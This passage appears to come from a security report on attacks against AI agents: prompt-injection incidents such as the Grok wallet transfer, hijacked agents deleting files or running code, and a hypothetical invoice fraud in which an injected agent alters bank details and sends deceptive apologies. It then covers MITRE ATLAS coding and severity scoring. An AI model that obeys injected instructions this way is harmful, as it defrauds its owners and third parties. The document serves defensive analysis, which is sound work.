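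Meta said it disabled the tool the day it discovered the problem. But The Next Web reports that more users lost access to their accounts two days later, while hackers claimed the method still worked. Some of those users may have only then noticed an earlier theft.

### Grok's wallet, May 2026

Bankr is a service that trades cryptocurrency on instructions posted on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. In early May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code that led Grok to authorise a transfer, which Bankr's bot carried out. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports a loss of 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000.

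BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr, about 80% of the funds had been returned and the rest was in dispute. If none of the disputed funds are returned, the final loss will be $30,000 to $40,000.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* quotes Bankr's founder as saying that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI don't. So Grok could spend money because another company's service, Bankr, turned its public posts into payment orders, and an inventory of the tools xAI had given Grok might have missed this. BeInCrypto adds that the attacker first gave the wallet a digital token that unlocked more transfer powers. CryptoSlate treats the token as only part of the explanation, but if it mattered, the attacker widened the agent's permissions before using them.

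### What researchers have shown to be possible

In the Cline, Instagram and Grok cases, attackers took over accounts, moved money and installed software, but nobody reported any destroyed data. The evidence that a hijacked agent will delete files comes from exercises. In October 2024, the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a PDF and asked Claude, using its computer-use feature, to deal with the document. MITRE records that the agent ran a command to delete the computer's entire file system.

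In May 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described an exercise, listed by MITRE as AML.CS0062, involving an agent built with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for AI agents. The agent had a search tool. The model filled in the search terms from the user's message, and the framework then ran part of those terms as program code instead of treating them as plain text. One message could therefore run code on the computer that hosted the agent, even though the tool was meant only for searching.

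The search tool was meant only to look things up, but an attacker could have done anything that the host computer allowed the agent's program to do. The weakness affected only agents that combined the search tool with one way of storing data, and Microsoft has fixed it. The fix was in ordinary code, so training the model to resist injections wouldn't have been a dependable substitute.

One case that MITRE classes as an exercise came close to being an incident, because it ran on the machines of real users who hadn't agreed to a test. In January 2026 a researcher published a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw, then known as ClawdBot, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. It made their agents run a command that contacted the researcher's server. He used this only to warn people.

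*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites where criminals had hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. These are attempts, with no confirmed losses.

### How to bound the damage

An owner can work out the most damage a hijacked agent could do, even without predicting how an attacker would hijack it. OWASP recommends designing the system as if an injection will eventually succeed, and the procedure below starts from that assumption.

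1. List the agent's tools and everything each one can reach, such as folders, accounts, email addresses and sums of money. Include powers that come from outside, like Grok's wallet, and any storage the agent shares with more powerful programs.
2. Mark each action as reversible or not. For a reversible action, write down how long the repair takes and what it can't recover.
3. Note who must approve each action, and what that person sees when deciding.
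4. Find the worst sequence. Take each irreversible action and look for earlier ones that would make it bigger, get it past the approver or delay its discovery.

A hypothetical property management company uses an agent to handle email, files and supplier payments. The company pays about 12 invoices a day, three of them for more than $2,000, totaling $300,000 a month.

| Action | Limit | Reversible? | Who approves |
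|---|---|---|---|
| Read email and files | Everything in the inbox and shared folder | Nothing to reverse | Nobody |
| Send email | Any address | No | Nobody |
| Edit or delete files | The shared folder, including the list of suppliers' bank details | Yes, from last night's backup | Nobody |
| Pay an invoice of up to $2,000 | Ten a day | Rarely | Nobody |
| Pay a larger invoice | The bank balance | Rarely | Finance manager |

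The obvious attack is to make the agent pay false invoices. The finance manager checks the bank statement every Friday, so the payments could continue for five working days:

$2,000 × 10 × 5 = $100,000

A patient attacker could take more by leaving the payment tool alone at first. Suppose a malicious email makes the agent replace the suppliers' bank details with the attacker's and then return to its normal work. The manager sees a genuine invoice for the right amount from a supplier she knows, and approves it. On Friday the payments match the invoices. If the first supplier complains after a month, the company may already have paid the attacker $300,000, and the agent could delay complaints by emailing the suppliers to apologise for late payment.

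A hijacked agent's ability to edit a file is dangerous when a payment depends on that file. Editing can seem like the safest of the agent's powers because the company can restore the file from a backup, but restoring it won't bring back the money.

Criminals in India have used a similar sequence without hijacking an agent. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes a warning from CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. Attackers changed business records or approval relationships, then let legitimate payment systems process the transactions without raising an alert. CERT-In didn't disclose how much money they took.

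The property company also has to consider a leak, since the agent can read every tenant's file and email it to anyone. That loss should be counted separately from the money. For the money, $300,000 is the figure to use when deciding whether the agent should have these permissions at all. The actual loss could be smaller, because a bank might stop the payments or a supplier might call after a week.

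### What the defences cost

The easiest change for the property company is to move the suppliers' bank details somewhere the agent can read but not edit them. The manager then makes each update herself after phoning the supplier. This interrupts the $300,000 sequence and requires a few calls a month.

Lower payment limits reduce losses but take more of the manager's time. If the agent may pay only $500 per invoice and $1,000 a day without approval, five days of false invoices cost at most $5,000 instead of $100,000. But if eight of the 12 daily invoices are for more than $500, and each takes five minutes to check, the manager's checking grows from 15 minutes a day to 40. Restricting email to existing contacts also adds work, because enquiries from new tenants must wait for a person, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who had broken into a contact's mailbox.

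Sometimes the owner stops using the agent altogether. Cline removed its report-sorting agent and decided that any replacement would have read-only access and no ability to run commands. When Meta disabled its assistant, people who were genuinely locked out lost one way to regain access.

Backups limit the damage from deletion only if the agent can't delete them too. In April 2026, a coding agent erased a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the backups were also lost. As in the Medicare portal case, this was an accident with no attacker involved. Nine seconds is too short for anyone to step in, so the protection has to be in place beforehand.

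A separate backup needs its own account and password, which must never be stored on the agent's computer. The company pays for the storage and for someone to practise restoring from it. After an attack, it still loses any work staff have done since the last backup. A backup that nobody can quickly delete will also keep personal data the company should have erased.

Human approval is the usual safeguard for actions that can't be undone, but it fails if the attacker can switch it off, as the Amazon Q code was designed to do. In a February 2026 exercise against OpenClaw, researchers needed only a victim's click on a malicious link to disable its confirmation setting. The setting should therefore be stored where neither the agent nor its control panel can change it.

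Approval prompts also protect users less than they may think. In October 2025 AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that its coding tools could run certain commands without asking the user. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a later flaw that let a malicious project run commands once the user had agreed to trust it. Users who trust a project with hundreds of files are approving many they haven't read.

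An attacker can also swamp the approver, just as false alarms swamp security analysts. Suppose the finance manager catches 95% of false payment requests when she has time, but only 50% when the agent has sent her 200 requests that day. An attacker makes five attempts. If her decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^5 = 23%

on a quiet day, and

1 − 0.5^5 = 97%

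on a busy one. The company can do better by suspending the agent's payments as soon as she rejects one request as suspicious. The attacker then gets through only if a false request passes before she catches one, which has a 5% chance on a quiet day and 50% on a busy one. The drawback is that every mistaken suspicion stops the company's payments until somebody has investigated.

When a rule can be written exactly, software should apply it without involving the manager. For example, software can check that an email address matches the one on an account, and do it as reliably the thousandth time as the first. Meta planned to add that check before it turned the assistant back on.

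## Recording an attack in MITRE ATLAS

An analyst who knows what an attack did can record it in ATLAS so that other people can compare it with earlier cases. Release 2026.07 has 68 cases. Each has a summary and a list of steps, and each step has a technique (what the attacker did), a tactic (what the attacker wanted from it), a short description and a pointer to the next step. A record can branch if one step led to several others. In one test on ChatGPT, a planted email led the chatbot both to store false memories and to start collecting data, so one step points to two others.

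### From a story to a list of steps

The analyst first writes down what happened in order, with one action per line. She then labels each line with a tactic and the technique that describes the action. Most techniques belong to only one tactic, so the technique determines the tactic. A few belong to several, and for those she chooses the tactic that matches what the attacker wanted at that moment.

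Finally, she asks of each step whether the attacker would have been content to stop there. If not, the step is a means to an end and doesn't belong under Impact. She also adds an Impact step for any loss the attack caused, even if the attacker didn't care about it.

The ID.me fraud is a clean example. MITRE records it in three steps:

1. The man used ID.me's service while applying for benefits (AI Model Access).
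2. The service matched his selfie to his forged licence (Evade AI Model, under Initial Access).
3. California approved dozens of the claims and paid him (Financial Harm, under Impact).

He would not have been content to stop after fooling the face check, so that step is a means. The money was the end.

### Tay's missing step

MITRE records the attack on Tay in four steps. Users reached the bot through Twitter, exploited its ability to learn from conversations, poisoned its training data with the "repeat after me" command, and so degraded the model. MITRE classifies the last step as Erode AI Model Integrity, under the tactic Impact, and describes Tay repeating the abuse unprompted to "innocent users".

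This coding treats a disputed account as settled. If Tay only echoed what people dictated, the last three steps are wrong. Microsoft was embarrassed whichever account is right, and MITRE writes that the users acted "with the intent of defacing Tay bot". But the record has no Reputational Harm step, so anyone who searches the catalogue for reputational damage will miss Tay, its most famous example.

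The record's age may explain this, since ATLAS added Reputational Harm only in 2023. But MITRE revises old records, and some now include techniques added after Reputational Harm.

A safer record would keep the first step, add Reputational Harm, and mention the poisoning in the summary as one of two explanations. No ATLAS technique would fit the dictated tweets well, even then, because users produced them with a command that Tay's makers had left in.

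PoisonGPT is the only case with a Reputational Harm step. Researchers edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter different from the original's. MITRE put users' loss of trust in the application under Erode AI Model Integrity, and their loss of trust in the original model's creators under Reputational Harm. That distinction is worth copying, though the record of the vulgar translations doesn't make it and lists damage to the company's reputation under Erode AI Model Integrity.

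### Is a bypass an end or a means?

Evade AI Model appears in 18 of the 68 cases, under three different tactics.

| Tactic | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 8 | Proofpoint's email filter, translation services, Google Photos |
| Defense Evasion | 6 | Cylance, Kaspersky, a phishing page detector |
| Initial Access | 4 | The Shanghai tax system, ID.me |

This grouping has some logic. In all four cases under Initial Access, the target was an identity check protecting an account, and in all six under Defense Evasion, it was a detector of malicious files, traffic or web pages. However, Proofpoint's filter is also such a detector, and ATLAS lists its bypass under Impact.

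The Cylance and Proofpoint records both end with the bypass. Researchers carried out both attacks, and neither record includes a victim who opened anything malicious, so later events don't explain the difference between the records. Most likely, different people wrote them and made different choices.

A bypass is arguably a means to an end. A malware author who wants a ransom gains nothing from the label "benign" itself, and would be just as happy if the computer had no antivirus. ATLAS defines its tactics by the attacker's aim, and the aim listed for Defense Evasion is to avoid detection by AI-enabled security software. Putting the bypass under Impact would also count the same attack twice, once for the bypass and again for the ransomware.

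To the product's owner, however, a published bypass is itself an impact, because it means the malware detector no longer does its job reliably for any customer. MITRE's description of Impact includes attempts to "manipulate" AI systems and to erode confidence in them. An exercise normally stops at the bypass, so a record that lists the bypass as a means may have no Impact step, and a reader could conclude that the flaw didn't matter.

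Coding by the attacker's aim is better, because the record can list the owner's loss as a separate step. If customers had stopped trusting Cylance after the bypass, for example, the record could add Reputational Harm. This rule moves Proofpoint to Defense Evasion but keeps the vulgar translations under Impact, because the attacker wanted the wrong translation itself. If a rival bypassed Cylance only to discredit it, that attack would also belong under Impact. The same disguised file could therefore fall under either tactic, which is an awkward result of defining tactics by aims.

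In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but ATLAS 2026.07 still has the single tactic. Anyone who also uses ATT&CK therefore has to decide which of the two new tactics applies. Disguised malware seems to belong under Stealth. The OpenClaw exercise, in which a malicious link switched off the agent's confirmation prompts, fits Defense Impairment better.

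### A real poisoning with no impact

The last step in the VirusTotal record is poisoned training data, which MITRE lists under Persistence. The record has no Impact step, but MITRE notes in the last step that the files had already misled several vendors. The attack had changed how working security products behaved, so the record should have an Impact step.

Erode Dataset Integrity fits best, because the uploader corrupted data that the vendors relied on. ATLAS added this technique only in 2025, long after the attack. Spamming AI System with Chaff Data would fit if the uploader meant to waste analysts' time, but nobody knows his intent.

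MITRE recorded no impact for the previous case, in which data was poisoned, but recorded two Impact steps, Erode Dataset Integrity and Erode AI Model Integrity, for a test that poisoned nothing. The test used a very large public dataset that consists of links to web pages. Researchers bought expired web addresses from the list, which would have let them replace the content that future users downloaded, but they only counted the downloads.

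The table gives the Impact steps for cases that earlier sections describe. Where there are none, it gives the last step.

| Case | Identifier | Impact steps |
|---|---|---|
| Web request detector | AML.CS0000 | None; ends with Evade AI Model, Defense Evasion |
| Botnet address detector | AML.CS0001 | None; ends with Evade AI Model, Defense Evasion |
| VirusTotal | AML.CS0002 | None; ends with poisoned data, Persistence |
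| Cylance | AML.CS0003 | None; ends with Evade AI Model, Defense Evasion |
| Shanghai tax fraud | AML.CS0004 | Financial Harm |
| Translation services | AML.CS0005 | AI Intellectual Property Theft, Evade AI Model, Erode AI Model Integrity |
| Proofpoint | AML.CS0008 | Evade AI Model |
| Tay | AML.CS0009 | Erode AI Model Integrity |
| Face identification service | AML.CS0012 | Evade AI Model |
| Kaspersky | AML.CS0014 | None; ends with Evade AI Model, Defense Evasion |
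| MathGPT | AML.CS0016 | Financial Harm, Denial of AI Service |
| ID.me | AML.CS0017 | Financial Harm |
| ShadowRay | AML.CS0023 | Financial Harm |
| LLM jacking | AML.CS0030 | Financial Harm |
| Claude deletes a file system | AML.CS0046 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Amazon Q | AML.CS0047 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Poisoned OpenClaw add-on | AML.CS0049 | External Harms |
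| OpenClaw malicious link | AML.CS0050 | None; ends with command execution, Execution |
| Distillation of Claude | AML.CS0056 | AI Intellectual Property Theft, Societal Harm, User Harm |
| Storm-2139 | AML.CS0057 | Societal Harm, Financial Harm |
| Semantic Kernel | AML.CS0062 | Machine Compromise |

### Counting the Impact steps

The 68 cases contain 67 Impact steps. The next table splits the cases into incidents, carried out by criminals, rivals or hostile users, and exercises, carried out by researchers or testers. A case also counts as an exercise if its steps mostly describe what an attacker could do. This gives 17 incidents and 51 exercises. For the 25 newest cases, the split matches MITRE's own labels of 6 incidents and 19 exercises.

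| Impact technique | Steps in incidents | Steps in exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Harm | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Financial Harm | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Evade AI Model | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Erode AI Model Integrity | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| External Harms, type not given | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Machine Compromise | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Denial of AI Service | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
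| Societal Harm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reputational Harm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Erode Dataset Integrity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost Harvesting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **53** | **67** |

Clearview AI, a face recognition company, is the hardest case to classify. A security researcher gained access to its private code through a misconfigured server. The case counts here as an exercise. Counting it as an incident would move one Erode AI Model Integrity step from the exercise column to the incident column.

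These are counts of steps, and a case can include several. One exercise on Google's Gemini assistant accounts for three of the 16 User Harm steps, because the researchers made the assistant produce toxic content, control devices in the victim's home and stream video of the victim. Twenty cases have no Impact step, and six of those are incidents.

The count of zero for Cost Harvesting is partly due to how MITRE classified the attacks. MITRE recorded the threat to MathGPT's query budget as Financial Harm, and used the same label for an exercise on desktop chat applications, where an attacker could have sent messages at the victim's expense.

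The tally also explains some odd maturity labels, because the labels seem to follow from the case records. Every Impact technique with at least one incident is labeled "realized", those with only exercises are "demonstrated", and those with no cases are "feasible". Evade AI Model is "realized" because of incidents such as the Shanghai fraud, where it appears under another tactic. Reputational Harm is only "demonstrated" because its single case is PoisonGPT. Adding it as a step in the Tay record would presumably raise it to "realized". Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is "feasible" because no case study uses it, despite the Arup incident.

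Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation has the opposite problem. Its only recorded incident is the Amazon Q attack. MITRE's summary mentions the syntax error that stopped the code, but the final step describes the agent deleting files and cloud resources. The technique is labeled "realized" because of this incident, even though the attack destroyed nothing.

### Harm that could have happened

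An Impact step may describe possible harm rather than harm that occurred. Of the 14 Impact steps in incidents, seven use words such as "can", "could", "may" or "potentially". For example, the record of the distillation campaign against Claude has one step for what the three Chinese companies took and two for how people might use the resulting models or be harmed by them. The step for LLM jacking describes what the stolen access could cost.

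The remaining seven steps describe harm as a fact. Amazon Q's is wrong and Tay's is disputed. The other five describe the Shanghai fraud, the ID.me fraud, a deepfake tool that got a criminal past an identity check, Anthropic's loss from distillation, and the loss to customers whose accounts Storm-2139 used. Five is a small basis for any claim about how often each kind of harm occurs.

All five Financial Harm steps in exercises are hypothetical too, since researchers don't usually steal money. Nearly half of the Financial Harm total therefore involves no lost money.

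Some attacks in the catalogue didn't achieve the technical effect. A piece of malware called Skynet included a message telling any AI model that examined it to report no malware. Check Point, a security company, tried the message on several models, and it fooled none of them. The record still has an Evade AI Model step. In the phishing detector case, one model missed the pages, but other parts of the system identified them. MITRE still added a User Harm step for the damage that stolen passwords may do.

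### What selection does to the counts

In 2022 Tidjon and Khomh analysed what they describe as 89 real-world attack scenarios, although the sources they list add up to 88: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the research literature. They wanted to know which techniques attackers used most, which parts of a system attackers targeted, and whether any threats were missing from ATLAS.

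Calling the 15 ATLAS cases "real-world" is generous. They were probably the first 15 in the catalogue's numbering, and if so, only three were attacks by real adversaries: VirusTotal, the Shanghai fraud and Tay. The other 12 were mainly tests by researchers on real products.

Those first 15 cases also involve different techniques from the later ones. Eleven of them use Evade AI Model and none uses prompt injection, while only seven of the 53 later cases use Evade AI Model and 30 use prompt injection. Tidjon and Khomh found that convolutional neural networks, a type of model often used on images, were among the most targeted. The same study today would probably find that language models are targeted far more often.

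Some of this shift is real, because companies have put language models into far more products since 2022, but it also reflects what researchers choose to test. Attackers may be fooling image models as often as before without anyone submitting a case.

A catalogue includes an attack only if somebody noticed it, made it public and wrote it up, and the chance of that differs greatly between kinds of attack. Suppose that in one year 1,000 attacks inflate companies' bills and 20 hijack AI agents. If one victim in 1,000 discloses an inflated bill, and researchers write up half of the hijackings, the catalogue gains one case of the first kind and ten of the second. A reader would conclude that hijackings are ten times as common as inflated bills, when inflated bills are 50 times as common as hijackings.

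Sources also differ in which incidents they include. The AI Incident Database depends on harm that became public, so it will tend to miss thefts that go unnoticed or unreported. Many ATLAS cases come from security companies, which have an interest in publishing impressive attacks on well-known products. Tidjon and Khomh examined 854 repositories of machine learning software and found that denial of service was one of the two most frequent vulnerabilities, but it appears in two of the 68 ATLAS cases. These results are compatible because a flaw that could crash a program is easy to find in its code, but people rarely write case studies about crashes.

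ATLAS has the same gaps for recent attacks. Version 2026.07 has no entry for the Cline, Instagram or Grok wallet attacks, although all three happened before July 2026 and affected real users or money. All of its Machine Compromise cases are exercises. An analyst who relied on the tally would conclude that attacks on agents are still mostly a research subject.

The counts also depend on how easy it is to submit a case. MITRE (2026) describes new submission workflows that make it easier for outsiders to propose case studies, and more submissions will mean more cases, even in a year with fewer attacks.

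The tally is still useful for finding precedents. Someone who has to classify an attack that hijacked an agent can read four Machine Compromise records and see how they end. But they can't use the tally to estimate how likely their company is to suffer the same kind of attack.

### How OpenClaw mapped its threats

ATLAS can also classify attacks that haven't happened yet. OpenClaw's threat model does this, but it gives all three of its Impact threats the same technique, Erode AI Model Integrity.

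| Threat | Remaining risk, by OpenClaw's rating | Better technique |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker runs commands on the user's machine | Critical | Machine Compromise (Local AI Agent) |
| Attacker uses up credits or computing power | High | Cost Harvesting, or Denial of AI Service if the agent stops working |
| Attacker makes the agent send offensive content | Medium | Reputational Harm |

An attacker who takes over a laptop through an agent does not need to degrade the model and would probably prefer that it keep working well.

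Timing may explain part of this. ATLAS added Machine Compromise only in March 2026, so an earlier author would have found no good entry for command execution. The other two choices are harder to excuse, because the better entries are years older.

MITRE coded a very similar attack differently. HiddenLayer researchers hid instructions on a web page, and OpenClaw followed them when a user asked it to summarise the page. The agent ran a script that added new instructions to a file it reads at the start of every conversation. From then on, even a "good morning" from the user made it fetch and carry out tasks from the researchers' server. MITRE's record of this attack ends with Machine Compromise.

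Recording an attack under the wrong technique can lead a defender to the wrong defences. For Erode AI Model Integrity, ATLAS suggests making the model more robust to adversarial inputs, which won't stop an attacker from using up a user's credits. For Cost Harvesting, it suggests budgets and limits on queries. The mistake did little damage here because OpenClaw recommends cost budgets and limits for each sender anyway. But anyone who combined OpenClaw's threat model with others would count three of its attacks as attacks on model integrity and none as attacks on machines, money or reputation.

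### Rules for a usable record

Most of these errors are easy to avoid.

- Put a bypass under Impact only if the wrong answer was itself what the attacker wanted. Otherwise, use Initial Access when it opened an account or a system, and Defense Evasion when it hid something malicious.
- Add an Impact step only for something that happened. Failed attempts and possible harms belong in the summary.
- Give each victim's loss its own step, and name the victim.
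- If the cause is in dispute, code the parts that aren't and describe the dispute in the summary.
- Read all the Impact definitions in the current release before choosing one, and note the release number in the record.
- Have a second person code the same list of steps separately. Where the two codings differ, the description is often too vague.

Under the second rule, an exercise that harmed nobody may have no Impact step, so people who search by impact won't find it. The summary should therefore name the Impact technique that would have applied.

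### An invented incident, coded from start to finish

Suppose an attacker sends a tenancy enquiry containing hidden instructions to the property management company whose agent handles email, files and supplier payments. The agent reads it, replaces three suppliers' bank details with the attacker's, and writes to the suppliers to apologise for late payment. Over the next three weeks the finance manager approves four genuine invoices worth $31,000, and the money goes to the attacker.

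He then sends another email telling the agent to delete the shared folder, but a filter blocks it. Eventually a plumber phones to ask for his money, and the company discovers the change. The bank recovers $9,000, and the company pays its suppliers again. The plumber has had to borrow to pay his staff. A tenant complains about the incident on a local forum, but no client leaves.

| Step | What happened | Technique | Tactic |
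|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker wrote the hidden instructions | Prompt crafting (AML.T0065) | Resource Development |
| 2 | Attacker emailed them to the company | Prompt delivery through a public channel (AML.T0093) | Initial Access |
| 3 | Agent read the email and obeyed it | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Execution |
| 4 | Agent changed the suppliers' bank details | Use of the agent's tools (AML.T0053) | Privilege Escalation |
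| 5 | Agent sent the suppliers false apologies in the company's name | Impersonation (AML.T0073) | Defense Evasion |
| 6 | Company paid $31,000 to the attacker | Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | Impact |
| 7 | Plumber borrowed money to pay his staff | External Harms (AML.T0048) | Impact |

Step 4 is the hardest to classify. ATLAS allows the use of an agent's tools to be recorded as Execution, Privilege Escalation or Lateral Movement. Privilege Escalation fits because the attacker couldn't edit the list and used the agent's permission to do so. The closest published case has the same tactic. In that exercise, researchers emailed false bank details to a company so that Microsoft's Copilot would give them to an employee who asked how to pay a supplier.

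Step 4 does not belong under Impact, because the attacker would not have stopped there. An edited list earns him nothing until somebody pays an invoice. A second coder might still choose Impact, since MITRE's description of that tactic mentions business processes that look fine but that an attacker has altered for his own benefit.

Step 7 uses the general technique because no sub-technique fits the plumber, just as none fitted the unpaid supplier in the spam example.

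The attempted deletion isn't recorded as a step, but the summary should mention it because it suggests that the attacker wanted to hide evidence or do further damage. The forum complaint isn't enough to record Reputational Harm, but several clients leaving and giving the theft as their reason would be.

The description of step 6 should include the $9,000 that the bank recovered, which reduces the company's loss to $22,000. ATLAS has no separate field for an amount of money.

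## Rating how severe an impact is

ATLAS lists impacts but doesn't rank them, so an analyst who can prevent only one needs a separate way to rate severity. Most rating schemes score a weakness by how much damage it could do. An estimate of expected loss also includes how often attacks happen and how much each one costs.

### CVSS version 4

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to score a software flaw. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. The Base score runs from 0 to 10 and has 11 inputs. Five describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what conditions it depends on, what privileges it requires, and whether another person has to do something.

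The other six metrics describe the damage. The rater chooses None, Low or High for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system, then does the same for any other systems harmed as a result. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* counts human safety among these "subsequent systems", so a rater can record injuries caused when a car misreads a stop sign. It has no field for offensive output or lost reputation. A chatbot's racist reply fits best as a loss of integrity, and the rater would enter the same thing if the bot gave the wrong opening hours.

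FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the Base score measures severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much a particular company depends on the system. Users can add these factors with the Threat and Environmental metrics, but according to Rapid7 (2023), many organisations don't, because it takes time they could spend on other things.

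CVSS has two advantages. Most people who handle software flaws already understand it, and each score comes with a short string that records every input, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see which inputs they dispute.

### Microsoft's classification for AI flaws

Microsoft announced separate severity ratings for AI systems in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023), and uses them to decide which reported flaws to fix first. It looks up the type of flaw in a table instead of using a formula, and rates the flaw mainly by what an attacker could do with it, while also considering how easy the attack is.

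| Type of flaw | Rating |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection or evasion that steals another user's data or takes privileged actions for them | Critical if the victim does nothing; Important if the victim has to click |
| Prompt injection or evasion that only changes the output | No rating; a "content-related issue" |
| Poisoning of a model whose decisions or content reach other users | Critical |
| Poisoning that affects only the attacker | Low |
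| Theft of a confidential model | Critical |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Not in scope |

Microsoft handles content-related issues through a separate process based on its principles for responsible AI. The table has no entry for outages or inflated bills, though Microsoft says its list may be incomplete.

This is a large change from Microsoft's 2019 guide, in which Marshall and colleagues rated evasion that lets something malicious go undetected as Critical, regardless of the consequences, and a flood of false alarms as Important. The newer approach is better for a company that has to sort thousands of reports, since most wrong answers from a model harm nobody. It works less well for security products, where a wrong answer is itself the harm.

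Microsoft's labels also don't exactly match CVSS score ranges. Tripwire's *Understanding Microsoft's CVSS v3.1 Ratings and Severity Scores* matched examples of each label to scores in the older version of CVSS, and started Critical at 9.6 and Important at 7.8. In CVSS itself, Critical starts at 9.0 and High at 7.0.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS version 4 score and raises it for systems that can act on their own. The current version dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

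The rater gives the system 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as whether it acts without approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The sum determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the scheme fills:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and expects to adjust it as companies report results.

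The uplift also helps in choosing a fix. If a minor flaw gets a high AIVSS score, most of the danger comes from the agent's freedom, and OWASP recommends restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw.

The final scores are less useful for ranking because most of them are near the top of the scale. In the first eight of OWASP's worked examples, CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4 become AIVSS scores from 8.9 to 10.0. OWASP advises against averaging scores or treating differences within a severity band as meaningful, but seven of those eight examples are in the same band, Critical. OWASP is also working on decision trees to help people decide what to fix based on the bands.

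### A defacement and a bypass, scored

Take two cases modelled on Tay and Cylance. In the first, any user can make a public chatbot post whatever he dictates, and people are already doing it. In the second, researchers have shown that adding some harmless text to malware gets it past an antivirus product, but no criminal is known to have used the method. These are reasonable CVSS inputs:

| CVSS input | Defacement | Bypass |
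|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements | None | None |
| Privileges required | Low (an ordinary account) | None |
| User interaction | None | Passive (somebody opens the file) |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | None | None |
| Integrity, vulnerable system | Low | Low |
| Availability, vulnerable system | None | None |
| Subsequent systems | None | None |
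| **Base score** | **5.3 (Medium)** | **5.3 (Medium)** |

Both cases start at 5.3 because CVSS records only that each system keeps running, leaks nothing and gives some wrong outputs. Surprisingly, the Threat metric then rates the defacement as more severe. The defacement stays at 5.3 because people are exploiting it, while the bypass falls to 2.1 (Low) because it has only been demonstrated. These scores fairly describe the current danger, but the bypass would return to 5.3 as soon as one criminal copied the method.

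Now the AIVSS factors. The chatbot remembers its conversations, as Microsoft said Tay would.

| AIVSS factor | Defacement | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Power of its tools | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes instructions in ordinary language | 1.0 | 0 |
| Uses its surroundings to decide | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unpredictable behaviour | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hard to audit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 1.0 | 0 |
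| Changing identity, other agents, self-modification | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **5.5** | **2.0** |

With weak defences in both cases, the defacement scores

5.3 + 4.7 × 0.55 × 1.00 = 7.9 (High)

and the bypass scores

5.3 + 4.7 × 0.20 × 0.97 = 6.2 (Medium)

So AIVSS ranks the defacement above the bypass. A hospital that relies on the antivirus product would probably rank them the other way round. An antivirus product has little freedom to act, so AIVSS adds little to its score, but the product can do great harm because people trust its verdicts. OWASP designed the scheme for agents, though, and an antivirus product is not a close fit. OWASP also describes the CVSS score as a floor, but giving the bypass credit for partial defences lowers its AIVSS score to 5.2, just below its CVSS score.

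Microsoft's classification depends on what caused the defacement, and the cause is still disputed for Tay. If the bot only echoed its users, they changed only its output and the flaw gets no security rating, but if it learned from them and repeated the abuse to others, this was poisoning and the flaw is Critical. The public might have seen the same tweets in both cases. The security product bypass has no clear rating either. Letting malware through isn't in itself a theft or a privileged action, but a rater who counts what the malware does next would probably choose Important, because somebody has to open the file.

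None of these schemes rates the content itself, though a scale for that may be coming. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that on 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity score for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safety restrictions. Anthropic is drafting the score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The score could help distinguish a chatbot that swears from one that gives dangerous instructions, but it probably wouldn't cover a wrong antivirus verdict.

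### Whether raters agree

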